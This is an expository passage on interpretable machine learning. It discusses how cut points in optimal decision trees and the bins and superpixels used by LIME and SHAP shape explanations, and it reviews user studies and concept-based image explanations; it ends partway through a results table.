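A condition such as "over 40" can't leak information the way a concept score can. It depends on a single measured number, so anybody who knows the number can check whether the condition holds. A decision tree built from such conditions is the model itself rather than an explanation of another model, so its fidelity is perfect. If a small tree still looks simpler than it is, the reason must be how its cut points were chosen.

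### Why tree searches want few yes-or-no columns

Older programs for growing decision trees are greedy. They pick the condition that best separates the classes, divide the training data by it, and repeat this within each part without ever going back. Newer ones search for the best tree overall. One of them, GOSDT, looks for the tree that minimises

$$\frac{\text{misclassified training examples}}{N} + \lambda \times (\text{number of leaves})$$

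where N is the number of training examples and λ is the price of a leaf. At λ = 0.001, an extra leaf is worth having only if it corrects more than one training example in a thousand.

*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier comparisons in which optimal trees were one to two percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on average, and up to ten points on some datasets. The paper measures interpretability mainly by the number of leaves, because people in user studies found trees with fewer leaves easier to understand.

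To find the best tree, the program tries each condition as the first split. Each split divides the examples into two groups, and the program then solves the same problem for each group, with fewer examples and one less level of depth. It saves the solution for each group so that it doesn't have to solve the same group twice. It also skips a condition once it can prove that no tree starting with it beats the best one found so far. Yes-or-no inputs speed up the search because each group of examples can be stored as a string of bits, which computers can intersect and count quickly. But with k columns and a depth of d, there may still be about (2k)ᵈ groups to solve, so each extra column can add a lot of computation.

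To binarise a numeric feature without losing anything, one can put a cut midway between each pair of neighbouring values in the training data. If three applicants are 23, 31 and 40 years old, cuts at 27 and 35.5 are enough, because any other cut would divide these people in the same way as one of the two or not divide them at all. A feature with kⱼ distinct values needs kⱼ − 1 cuts, so M features need

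$$\sum_{j=1}^{M}(k_j - 1)$$

columns. This sum can be very large. McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, give several examples. The 23 features of a credit dataset from the company FICO become 1,917 columns, and nine features of Dutch criminal records become 53,890. The largest dataset that Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *ArborEnum*, used has 1.54 million. They also cite a count of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees of depth 4 for only 20 columns.

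### Guessing the cut points

McTavish and colleagues reduce the number of columns with a method they call threshold guessing. It gets its cut points from a boosted ensemble, a model that adds up the votes of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. The steps are:

1. Train the ensemble on the numeric features.
2. Collect every threshold in its trees and discard all other possible cuts.
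3. Remove the threshold that does least to separate the classes.
4. Train the ensemble again with the thresholds that remain.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for as long as accuracy on the training data doesn't fall.
6. Search for the best small tree on the columns that are left.

The ensemble can also speed up the final search. The program can stop working on any group of examples once it finds a subtree that makes no more mistakes on them than the ensemble does, on the assumption that no subtree will make fewer.

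For the credit data, the ensemble had 40 trees with one condition each, so at most 40 of the 1,917 columns remained. With all the columns, GOSDT ran out of memory on a machine with 125 GB. With only the guessed columns and a depth limit of five, it took 48 seconds on average, or 10 seconds if it also used the ensemble's mistakes as a guide. When the thresholds came from an ensemble of 30 two-level trees, which can have up to 90, the search exceeded its 30-minute limit. The number of cuts in the vocabulary therefore depends partly on what the computer can handle.

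McTavish and colleagues prove a guarantee for the result. Let T be the original ensemble and t\* the best tree on the remaining columns. Let t′ be any single tree that gives the same answers on the training data as the final, retrained ensemble. With L for training error and H for the number of leaves,

$$L(t^*) \le L(T) + \lambda\,(H_{t'} - H_{t^*})$$

The proof starts with the removal of thresholds, which stops before accuracy falls. The retrained ensemble is therefore at least as accurate as T, and so is t′. The search could have returned t′, so if it returned t\* instead, t\* must be at least as good after both trees are penalized for their number of leaves.

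Suppose λ is 0.001, t′ has 40 leaves and t\* has seven. The small tree's training error is then at most 3.3 percentage points above the ensemble's. If a tree needs hundreds of leaves to imitate the ensemble, the guarantee is very weak. It also holds only if the search allows trees as deep as t′, and many of the experiments stopped at depth five. Finally, it compares the small tree with the ensemble, not with the best tree that the discarded cuts would have allowed.

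An ensemble that fits the data poorly also supplies poor cut points. On 100 points arranged in two spirals, an ensemble of 40 one-condition trees was only 75% accurate, because it adds up separate effects of the two coordinates, while membership of a spiral depends on both together. Small trees built from its thresholds had a worse balance of size and accuracy than trees built from all 180 columns. The difference disappeared when the thresholds came from an ensemble of 20 three-level trees.

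On real data, losing cut points mostly lowered training accuracy. One dataset records whether drivers accepted a coupon for takeaway food. DL8.5, another tree program, ran out of time searching all 87 columns, but the best tree found by then was right on 80.3% of the training examples. With only the thresholds from 40 one-condition trees, training accuracy fell to 73.8%. On new examples, accuracy was 74.7% with all the columns and 73.5% with the reduced set, a gap no larger than the variation between test sets. The additional cuts had mainly helped the tree fit peculiarities of the training data.

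### The price of six thresholds

One of the trees that McTavish and colleagues found for the credit data has seven leaves and six conditions. It predicts that applicants will repay if their "external risk estimate" is above 78.5 and that they will default if it is 70.5 or lower. For those in between, it uses two cuts on the number of months since the last credit inquiry, one on the percentage of accounts with a balance, and one on the average age of the accounts. It correctly classifies 71.7% of the training examples and 71.9% of the test examples.

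Someone who has the list of 40 columns needs log₂ 40, or 5.3, bits to name each condition in the tree, and 32 bits to name all six. Naming them from the full 1,917 takes 10.9 bits each, or 65 in total, although the tree has seven leaves in both cases.

The higher figure is fairer for a single tree. The method picked the 40 columns by looking at who had defaulted, so nobody could reconstruct the list from the applicants' features alone. Stating which 40 of the 1,917 they are takes about 276 bits. The list would save bits overall after about 50 conditions, or eight trees of this size that shared the same cuts, but for one tree, naming the six cuts directly takes fewer bits.

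The 33 bits that the shorter list seems to save are few compared with the 7,200 or so needed to specify which training examples the tree misclassifies (28.3% of about 8,400). The penalty for each leaf also happens to be large enough to account for naming a cut. At λ = 0.001, a leaf adds the same penalty as 8.4 mistakes. At this error rate, each further mistake adds about 1.3 bits to the list of corrections, so the leaf penalty is equivalent to about 11 bits, almost exactly the number needed to name one of 1,917 cuts. This is a coincidence, since McTavish and colleagues just tried several values of λ. At 0.0005, which they also used, the penalty is equivalent to only half the bits needed to name a cut.

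The bits needed to specify the cuts matter more for small datasets. For the 100 points in the two spirals, naming one of the 180 cuts takes 7.5 bits. A tree with ten cuts therefore needs 75 bits for its thresholds, while listing all the labels takes only 100.

Another advantage of the tree is that its thresholds are in the original units and it runs without the ensemble. A concept bottleneck model can't run without its concept detector, but one could delete the ensemble once the search ended and still apply the tree by hand. Threshold guessing hides almost nothing about what the model does, but it does hide that somebody chose the cut points beforehand and which other trees would have performed as well.

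### Charging for a threshold

Tree programs can penalize the choice of a threshold from the start. Quinlan, in *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5* (1996), added such a penalty to C4.5, his own greedy program. C4.5 rates a condition mainly by its information gain, the average number of bits by which it reduces the uncertainty about an example's class. A numeric feature with N distinct values has N − 1 possible thresholds, and any of them might seem informative by luck. Before this change, the program therefore favoured numeric features with many values over categories, which have no threshold to choose.

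Quinlan derives the charge from minimum description length, with a receiver who already has the examples' features but not their classes. For a condition on a category, naming the feature is enough. A condition on a number also needs its threshold, which takes log₂(N − 1) more bits. If D is the set of examples that reach this point in the tree, the adjusted gain per example is

$$\text{Gain} - \frac{\log_2(N-1)}{|D|}$$

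For 1,000 examples with 1,000 different values, the penalty is 0.01 bits per example. For 20 examples with 20 different values, it is 0.21 bits, and the information gain in a two-class problem is at most one bit. The penalty therefore mostly affects conditions low in the tree, where few examples remain and it is easy to find a threshold that separates the classes by chance. If none of a feature's thresholds gains enough information to offset the penalty, the program ignores the feature at that point.

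On 20 datasets, the new version's trees had 4% fewer errors on average and were 12% smaller. On a diabetes dataset, the average tree size fell from 128 to 44 and the error rate from 28.3% to 25.4%. But on the smallest dataset, with 57 examples of labour contracts, the error rate rose from 16.7% to 19.1%.

Quinlan also ran what amounts to a random-vocabulary control. He added 20 random features to every dataset, ten numeric and ten categorical. The old version's error rate rose by 12% on average, while the new version's rose much less. The table compares the two versions on some of the enlarged datasets.

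| Dataset with random features | Old error | New error | Old tree size | New tree size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colic | 20.1% | 15.1% | 39.9 | 8.9 |
| Heart disease (heart-c) | 30.3% | 22.6% | 52.0 | 24.9 |
| Hepatitis | 23.9% | 19.1% | 20.4 | 5.6 |
| Waveform | 28.0% | 30.1% | 48.9 | 27.9 |

Across all 20 datasets, the new trees had 10% fewer errors and were a third smaller. A threshold on random numbers rarely gains enough information to offset the penalty, so the program usually rejects it. But the penalty can be too strict. On the waveform data, the tree became smaller but less accurate.

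Usama Fayyad and Keki Irani had proved that the most informative threshold never falls between two neighbouring values whose examples all belong to the same class, so a program can skip such thresholds. Quinlan's penalty still counts them, because the receiver doesn't have the class labels and so couldn't tell which thresholds to skip. If somebody uses the labels to reduce a feature from 1,000 values to three ranges and then runs C4.5, the program has only two possible thresholds to choose from, so the penalty is one bit instead of ten. The penalty works only if it counts the thresholds that were available before the feature was divided into ranges.

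Fayyad and Irani also used description length to cut features in advance. Their rule divides a feature's range at the most informative threshold, but only if the gain exceeds the description length that the division adds, and then repeats this on each part. Some features end up with several cuts and others with none, so the data determine how many ranges each feature has.

Cutting numbers into ranges beforehand could improve accuracy. Quinlan quotes a 1995 study by Dougherty, Kohavi and Sahami in which C4.5 did significantly better with ranges on two datasets and not significantly worse on any. Although ranges contain less information than the original numbers, they probably helped because the old C4.5 had too many thresholds to choose from and no penalty for choosing among them. Once Quinlan added a penalty, C4.5 did better with the original numbers than with ranges cut beforehand. This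 suggests that some of the benefit of a coarse vocabulary came from limiting the search for thresholds, and that an explicit penalty for each threshold does this better.

### Good trees that coarse cuts leave out

Many different trees may fit the same data almost equally well. The Rashomon set contains every tree within a chosen margin of the best one. Babbar and colleagues searched for such trees in the credit data and found 542, of which 528 were within their margin. Someone who sees only one of these trees can't tell that there were hundreds of others, which may use different features or give a particular applicant a different answer.

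The choice of cuts limits which of these trees a search can find. Babbar and colleagues note that reliably measuring a feature's importance across many good trees requires discarding as little as possible beforehand, though they used threshold guessing to keep their experiments manageable. Heile and colleagues consider threshold guessing unsuitable for this purpose. It keeps the thresholds that one ensemble needs, and other good models may need different ones.

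Their own program, ArborEnum, accounts for every threshold without trying each one. Moving a cut past x training examples changes the number of mistakes by at most x. Suppose a tree's score is its number of mistakes plus a fixed penalty per leaf, and the highest score allowed is 75. If the best tree with a certain cut scores 85, every tree with that cut moved by fewer than ten examples will still score above 75, so the program skips those cuts.

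With this shortcut, an exact search over all thresholds finished within 100 hours on 14 of 20 datasets. On bicycle rental records, it took 23 minutes, while the only earlier exact method to finish took 24 hours. Approximate versions were much faster. On every dataset where they finished, the better ones found an average of at least 94.5% of the good trees.

To see what coarse cuts miss, Heile and colleagues ran the program on eight datasets, starting with no cuts on the numeric features and adding them in rounds. After each round they counted the good trees, the features that appeared in at least one of them, and the examples on which two good trees disagreed. All three counts were too low when the cuts were coarse. The features usually appeared early, although on some datasets new ones kept appearing until late in the run. The disagreements took longer to emerge, and the full set of good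 trees took longest.

The number of trees is the least interesting of the three. If a tree with a cut at 70.5 is good, one with a cut at 71.5 probably is too, so finer cuts produce many near copies. New features and new disagreements are harder to dismiss. If two equally good trees give different answers for an applicant, the data don't determine which answer is right for her, and a bank using coarse cuts might never find this out.

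Heile and colleagues also prove a limit on how much accuracy coarse cuts can lose. Suppose that for every possible cut, one of the available cuts sends all but at most δ training examples the same way. Then for trees of depth d,

$$\text{cost of best tree with available cuts} - \text{cost of best tree with all cuts} \le (2^d - 1)\,\delta$$

This holds because we can start with the best tree that can use any cut and replace each of its cuts with the nearest available one, which leaves the number of leaves the same. Each replacement sends at most δ examples a different way, so it adds at most δ mistakes. A tree of depth d has at most 2ᵈ − 1 cuts, so the replacements add at most (2ᵈ − 1)δ mistakes in total.

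This bound is very loose for practical cuts. With 10,000 examples, all with different values, and three cuts per feature at the quartiles, δ is about 2,500. For trees of depth five, the bound allows 77,500 extra mistakes, far more than there are examples. To guarantee at most 100 extra mistakes, δ can be no more than 3, which may take up to 1,429 cuts per feature. The actual loss is usually much smaller, because the examples between two neighbouring cuts rarely all end up on the wrong side. But the theorem doesn't show that a few cuts per feature are enough, so anyone who claims they are has to show it by experiment.

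Guessed thresholds can speed up the search without restricting the result. One version of ArborEnum uses them only to estimate how good a split is likely to be, and the final trees may use any threshold. On Helena, the dataset with 1.54 million possible cuts, this version took about three minutes. A version that considered all thresholds for its estimates took 80 hours and found the same number of good trees. The exact search didn't finish, so both versions may have missed some. On the credit data, the faster version took 35 seconds. Such searches once required cutting features coarsely in advance, but this is becoming less necessary for trees of this size.

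### A threshold on a computed score

A cut on age is easy to understand because everybody knows what age is. But when an input is itself the result of a calculation, even a short condition can take a lot of explaining.

McTavish and colleagues compare four sets of rules for the credit data, two from their own trees and two from a rule learner by Dash, Günlük and Wei. Every rule for predicting repayment in all four sets has a condition on the external risk estimate. The shortest set has one rule, which predicts repayment if the estimate is above 71 and the accounts are more than 47 months old on average. It was right on 70.9% of the test examples, compared with 71.9% for the seven-leaf tree. Both figures come from a single split of the data.

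Judging by its name, the external risk estimate is itself a prediction of credit risk from outside the dataset. If so, the rule mostly repeats another model's prediction. An applicant who asks why the bank turned her down learns that her estimate was 68, but not why. As with "striped" in a concept bottleneck model, the rule's full complexity includes the program that computes the estimate, though "striped" has a meaning that people already know.

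Not every calculated input causes this problem. The Dutch criminal records include the logarithm of the number of earlier cases and the square of the person's age, both of which can be defined in one line. A tree gains nothing from the square of age, because a cut at 900 divides people exactly as a cut on age at 30 does. The extra feature gives the search more columns without making the explanation more complex. McTavish and colleagues' trees for COMPAS, a set of American arrest records, use only plain facts such as age, sex and the number of earlier offences. One with seven leaves classified 68.9% of the test examples correctly. It is a better example of a simple model than the credit tree, which also has seven leaves.

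Readers may need a codebook even for plain features. One of the credit tree's cuts on "months since the last inquiry" is at −7.5. A span of time can't be negative, so the values below the cut are presumably codes for special cases, and a reader can't interpret the condition without knowing what they mean.

One could gauge how much complexity the external risk estimate contains by fitting a tree without it. If a tree on the other 22 features needs 50 leaves to reach the same accuracy, the seven-leaf tree is small largely because of the calculation behind the estimate. If seven or eight leaves are still enough, the estimate was only a convenient summary of facts that the tree could have used directly.

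## Local explanations built on binned features

In a small decision tree, a condition such as "age over 30" is part of the model. Similar conditions can also explain a model that doesn't contain them. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a single prediction of any model and needs only the model's outputs. It has three steps:

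1. Translate the input into a few yes-or-no features.
2. Make thousands of variations by switching some of these features off at random, and run the model on each.
3. Fit a weighted sum of the yes-or-no features to the model's outputs, giving more influence to variations that resemble the original.

The weighted sum is a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the complicated one, and its weights are the explanation. The translation in the first step sets the explanation's vocabulary, and LIME normally fixes that vocabulary before running the model. *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* (Sokol and Flach, 2024) examines what this step does to text, images and tables.

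### Switching off words, patches and ranges

Text is the easiest case. Each word becomes a feature, and switching the feature off means deleting the word. Most text models accept a shorter sentence, and readers can easily imagine one.

For images, the features are patches of neighbouring pixels. An image model can't accept a picture with holes, so the program has to paint over the patches it switches off, and the colour it uses affects the result. Sokol and Flach tested this on a photograph of a dog in snow, which a classifier had labelled an Eskimo dog with 84% probability. They divided the picture into 11 patches and covered all but one. With black paint, the probability fell to 15%. With each patch painted in its own average colour, which is LIME's usual method, it was still 78%, because the coloured patches form a blurry mosaic of the original and so don't remove the information. In their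 tests on other photographs, average colours always hid the least, and they hid even less as the patches got smaller.

In the original LIME paper, a classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. One criticism of this result is that painting a patch of snow in its average colour doesn't hide it, because it still looks like snow. But this fault should make snow seem less important than it is, so it gives little reason to doubt that the snow mattered.

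Tables need the most translation into yes-or-no features. If a feature's value is 70 and the cuts are at 40 and 80, the yes-or-no feature is "between 40 and 80", and both 10 and 95 count as "no". By default, LIME cuts each numeric feature at its quartiles, which gives four bins with equal numbers of training examples. To make a variation, it picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from that bin. With ten features, the quartiles divide the data into about a million boxes (4¹⁰). The yes-or-no features can distinguish only 1,024 combinations (2¹⁰), because for each feature they merge the three bins that don't contain the original value.

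### What the weight of a bin means

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out the weights that LIME converges to with many variations. If every variation has the same influence, the weight of a feature is

$$\beta = (\text{average output in the original's bin}) - (\text{average output in the other bins})$$

Variations have less influence on the explanation if they fall into different bins from the original. But with the default setting that Garreau and von Luxburg analyse, a variation that falls into a different bin for every feature still has about half the influence of one that falls into all the same bins. The explanation is therefore much less local than the method's name suggests.

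The formula doesn't include the feature's exact value, so two people who share a bin on every feature get the same explanation, apart from random variation, even if the model gives them opposite answers.

Suppose a model uses only age and outputs 1 above 30 and 0 otherwise. Ages are spread evenly from 0 to 80, so the quartile cuts are at 20, 40 and 60. The average output in the bin from 20 to 40 is 0.5. An extra cut at 30 splits this bin into halves with averages of 0 and 1.

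| Cuts | Average output in each bin | Weight for a 25-year-old | Weight for a 35-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| 20, 30, 40, 60 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | −0.75 | +0.50 |

The model's prediction for the 35-year-old is positive because of her age. The explanation shows her age counting slightly against her when it uses the quartile cuts, but strongly in her favour once the extra cut is added, although the model hasn't changed.

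Cuts far from her age also affect the weight LIME gives it. Adding a cut at 70 to the quartile cuts changes that weight from −0.17 to −0.25. LIME picks each bin equally often, so the extra bin produces more variations with high ages, where the output is 1.

A feature that the model uses can also get zero weight. Suppose the output is 1 for ages 20 to 30, 0 for ages 30 to 40, and 0.5 for everyone else. If one bin covers ages 20 to 40, its average output is 0.5, the same as in the other bins, so its weight is zero. The output within this bin depends entirely on age, but the two opposite effects cancel out in the average.

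More bins don't always give a better explanation, because effects can cancel even when a model's output steadily rises or falls with each feature. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model with ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10. With four bins per feature, the explanation's weights were clearly different from zero. With five, they were all close to zero, because the example was in the middle bin of every feature and the effects of the bins above and below it cancelled out.

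Quartile bins add little complexity to an explanation, even when the definition of the features is counted. "Cut every column into four equal groups" is a one-line rule, and it doesn't use the model's outputs to choose the cuts. The complexity that the bins leave out appears as error in the surrogate, which must treat everyone in a bin alike, such as everyone aged 20 to 40. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that the surrogate generally has some error even when the model is linear.

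### How much real explanations change

SHAP, the other widely used method for explaining single predictions, gives each feature a share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. It bases each share on how much the output changes when that feature is added to various groups of other features. SHAP doesn't bin numbers itself, but people often bin them while preparing the data.

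Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model on US census data to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. Without changing the model, he replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin, using three, five or ten bins that either had equal widths or held equal numbers of people. For 120 people, he compared how much binning changed the weight of age in the explanation with how much that weight changed when he reran the explanation method.

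The change from binning was larger in all six conditions with SHAP, by factors of 2.4 to 59, but in only two with LIME, both with three bins. Patel had switched off LIME's own binning for this test. LIME's weights vary so much between runs that someone comparing two single explanations usually couldn't tell whether the bins had made a difference. The model's answer changed for at most 5.8% of people, and the three most important features typically stayed the same.

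Patel also proves that binning an input for the usual version of SHAP is equivalent to explaining the original model's output for a different person. With three equally wide bins, everyone under about 41 is treated as 29.2 years old. An explanation that readers take to be about a 40-year-old may therefore be accurate for a 29-year-old instead.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found larger changes in the order of feature importance. For one person in their census data, putting age into 12 bins without changing the model moved age from the most important feature to the fifth. When they retrained the model on binned ages, age moved by up to 20 places for some people.

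They also searched for cuts that would make age look as unimportant as possible, while requiring the SHAP weights to add up to the model's original yes or no for at least as many people as with equally wide bins. The search usually made age look less important than equally wide bins did, and at least 88% of the explanations still matched the model's answer. Matching a yes or no is a weak test, but an auditor might well accept it. A lender could thus hide its use of age through an ordinary-looking choice of age groups.

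### Patches on scanned documents

The equivalent choice for images is how to divide them into patches. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, used LIME with several kinds of patch to explain a classifier of scanned documents. Some patches came from Quickshift and SLIC, standard programs that group nearby pixels of similar colour. The alternatives were boxes around each piece of text and a plain grid.

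Consistency is the correlation between patch rankings across repeated runs. R² is the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces. For the insertion score, the researchers start with a blank page and restore the most important patches first. The score is high if the model's confidence in its original answer becomes high after only a few patches are restored.

| Patches | Consistency | R² | Insertion score |
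|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The plain grid is a kind of random-vocabulary control, because it ignores what is on the page. It was more consistent than the text boxes, and its R² was nearly as high. Most of the improvement on these two measures therefore doesn't depend on the patches being meaningful. It probably comes from using few patches, since consistency fell as their number rose. The text boxes' higher insertion score is better evidence that their boundaries suit this model.

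The patches also affected whether LIME revealed a known flaw. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that indicate their type, and earlier studies had found that classifiers rely on them. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents. With text boxes as patches, LIME ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC, the code was in the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. SLIC had merged the small codes with their surroundings. The comparison somewhat favours text boxes because it includes only documents where LIME ranked the code first using them, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

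On ordinary photographs, SLIC does better than a grid. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested over 300 combinations of patches, sampling and formulas on 1,000 images. They scored each explanation by how much more the model's confidence fell when they covered the important pixels first than when they covered the unimportant ones first. People usually choose between methods by name, but in these tests the patches affected the score more than the formula did. Switching from a grid to SLIC raised LIME's average score from 15.0 to 17.4, while switching from LIME's formula to SHAP's raised it only from 17.4 to 17.5.

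### Better bins and what they cost

One remedy is to fit the bins to the model's outputs, which in the age example would put a cut at 30. Sokol and Flach compared quartile bins with regions chosen by a decision tree on four datasets. For Boston house prices, a tree with 80 regions separated high prices from low ones better than 441 regions made from quartile bins. But they scored the trees on the data they had fitted them to, and the quartile bins were set without using prices, so the comparison favours the trees.

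Fitted bins reduce the explanation's error but make its vocabulary more complex. Someone has to state the cuts, which now depend on the model's answers, as they do in threshold guessing. If the cuts are also fitted separately around each person, explanations become hard to compare. One applicant's reason may be "age 30 to 40" and another's "age 27 to 33", and these ranges may mean nothing to either applicant.

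Another option is to replace the weighted sum with a small tree whose cuts are fitted to the model. A tree with one cut perfectly explains the model that outputs yes above 30. Trees can also represent features that matter only in combination, which a sum of separate weights can't. But they describe gradual effects poorly. If a score rises steadily from 0 to 1 with age, a tree needs ten leaves to stay within 0.05 of it, while a straight line needs only a slope and a starting point.

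One could also leave the numbers unbinned, so that each weight is a slope. In Patel's test, this lowered LIME's median R² from about 0.62 to 0.545. Bins may have fitted better because they can represent an effect that is strongest in the middle of a range, which a single slope can't. People also tend to think in ranges. Sokol and Flach point out that "high sugar content" is a more natural reason than "70 g of sugar per 100 g".

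If the bins have to stay, the explanation can include how mixed the model's answers are in each one. A suitable measure is Gini impurity, which for yes-or-no answers is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of yes answers. With quartile bins in the age example, the impurity is 0.5, the maximum, in the bin from 20 to 40 and zero in the others. This would show readers that the model's answer changes inside that bin. An overall R² is less informative. In Patel's test, LIME's median R² stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 for every choice of bins, even when the weight of age changed by much more than the noise.

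This makes the explanation longer, adding four numbers for every feature. A bin can also be mixed because of other features. If a model used only income, every age bin would contain both answers, and no new cut on age would help. To tell whether age or another feature makes a bin mixed, someone has to vary age alone while holding the other features fixed, which takes more runs of the model for every bin.

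## What newly named concepts cost the people who use them

A new word can shorten an explanation, but the reader has to look it up, remember it and apply it. Counting bits doesn't measure that effort. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured it by timing people as they used sets of rules.

### Rules about the tastes of aliens

The rules were about invented aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. The recipe version linked an alien's circumstances, such as rain or a grumpy mood, to groups of food, and the clinical version used the same logic to link symptoms to classes of drugs. Every question had a different alien with its own rules.

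Participants did three tasks. In simulation, they worked out a recommendation from the rules. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation followed from the rules. In the counterfactual task, they said whether changing one fact about the alien affected the recommendation's correctness.

Each domain had three experiments. The first varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each rule's output (2 or 5). The second introduced one, three or five new concepts, and the third varied how often the same conditions recurred. In the second experiment, half of the questions gave each concept a name and a line defining it, and the other half spelled the concept out wherever it was needed. An earlier paper by the same group, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), has an example in which "windy"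 means "checking the news or coughing". Later rules mention only "windy" in the named version but repeat the whole phrase in the unnamed version.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, with 150 in each experiment. They kept only those who correctly answered all three questions in a practice set, and dropped six more who took over five minutes on a question. This left 367 people, including 62 in the recipe version of the concept experiment and 55 in the clinical one.

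The table shows how each change affected response time, in seconds. It covers correct answers only.

| Change to the explanation | Recipe | Clinical |
|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more line | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more term in each output | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| Conditions repeated once more | +0.9 | +1.9 |

Both effects of the concepts were statistically significant in both domains, and repetition had no significant effect in either. The effects of lines and output terms were significant in only one domain. (The paper's text says that this was the recipe domain, but its p-values point to the clinical one.)

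None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so most of the difficulty probably appeared as longer response times. The odds of a correct answer were roughly a fifth lower with unnamed concepts in both domains, but this could be chance. Participants rated the unnamed versions as a little easier, though people who are paid per task have a reason to prefer whatever is quicker.

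### Why the names didn't save time

Both papers had predicted the opposite, that a named concept would be quicker to use than long clauses containing its definition. The prediction was sensible, because a reader can work out once whether a concept such as "windy" applies and then reuse the answer. Narayanan and colleagues compared such names to labels for the nodes of a neural network, so the result is directly relevant to explanations built from labelled features.

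Lage and colleagues suggest that when a concept is unnamed, readers can find the answer in one long line instead of going back and forth between two, and that definitions may make the rules harder to scan. The named versions also had three more lines on average, but at about a second per line, that explains only three of the 8 to 13 extra seconds.

The names also had little chance to be useful, because each appeared only twice after its definition. If a concept has two conditions, spelling it out twice takes four conditions. Naming it also takes four, two for the definition and one for each use of the name. With ten uses, the count would be 20 without the name and 12 with it. In the parity example, the word "odd" replaced 1,024 conditions, and its definition needed only 28. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about words that shorten an explanation that much.

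The six seconds per concept is an average over named and unnamed concepts, so it measures the effort of handling another idea, whether or not the idea has a name. Comparing it with the one second per line is also not quite fair, because readers could skip lines that didn't apply to the alien but needed every concept to reach the answer.

The biggest limitation is that participants had no time to learn the words, because each new alien came with new definitions. A name like "windy" for coughing is also worse than an unfamiliar word, because its ordinary meaning interferes. By contrast, a doctor who has used the word "febrile" for twenty years doesn't look it up. Lage and colleagues list the familiarity of a concept among their open questions.

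### Chunks that people already know

In 1956, the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory at once. An item can be a chunk that contains a lot of information. The letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember as nine items but easy as three, CIA, FBI and NSA. This works only for someone who already knows the abbreviations and so doesn't need to be given their definitions.

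There is some evidence that the same is true of rules. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues, in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes helped them work out a program's answer faster. The result is modest, but together with the alien experiments it suggests that the effort a word takes to use depends mostly on whether the reader has met it before. The same vocabulary can therefore be harder for one audience than for another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that interpretability researchers may understand explanations that subject-matter experts don't, and vice versa.

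### Familiar words and unfamiliar photographs

Explanations of image classifiers that use familiar words such as "bed" or "dog" should not require readers to learn new concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that these explanations have other problems.

Many of these methods take a trained classifier and a probe dataset, which is a second collection of photographs in which people have labelled concepts. They then look for concepts that correlate with the classifier's outputs or neurons. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one classifier of 365 kinds of scene using two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The top concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice-rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. Of the 123 neurons that got a label from both datasets, 60 got very different ones.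 For example, one neuron was labelled "pool-table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other.

The classifier was the same each time, so these differences come from the photographs. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's, and "dog" was a top concept for cornfields only when Pascal was used. A reader who sees "dog" in an explanation can't tell which dataset produced it. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data, but admit that few labelled datasets exist.

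They also tested whether the concepts were easier to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. They trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from a standard image network's features, and scored them by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For birds, it was 2.3% for the attributes used as concepts and 65.9% for the species. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five of its main concepts, which ranged from "toilet" at 39.9% down to "screen door" at 9.6%.

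Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that such explanations are probably wrong about how the model works, since it can hardly recognise a bathroom by first recognising something harder to recognise. This is a good reason for suspicion but not proof, because many unreliable cues can together give a reliable answer. If nine independent cues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 90% of the time. Real cues are less independent, however, and a model is unlikely to rely much on a screen door it can barely detect.

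### How many concepts a person can check

In the same paper, 125 people from Mechanical Turk used explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They marked which concepts were present in each of ten photographs. The explanation's weights turned their marks into scores for four classes, and the highest-scoring class counted as their prediction of the model's answer. A fourth group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

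| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
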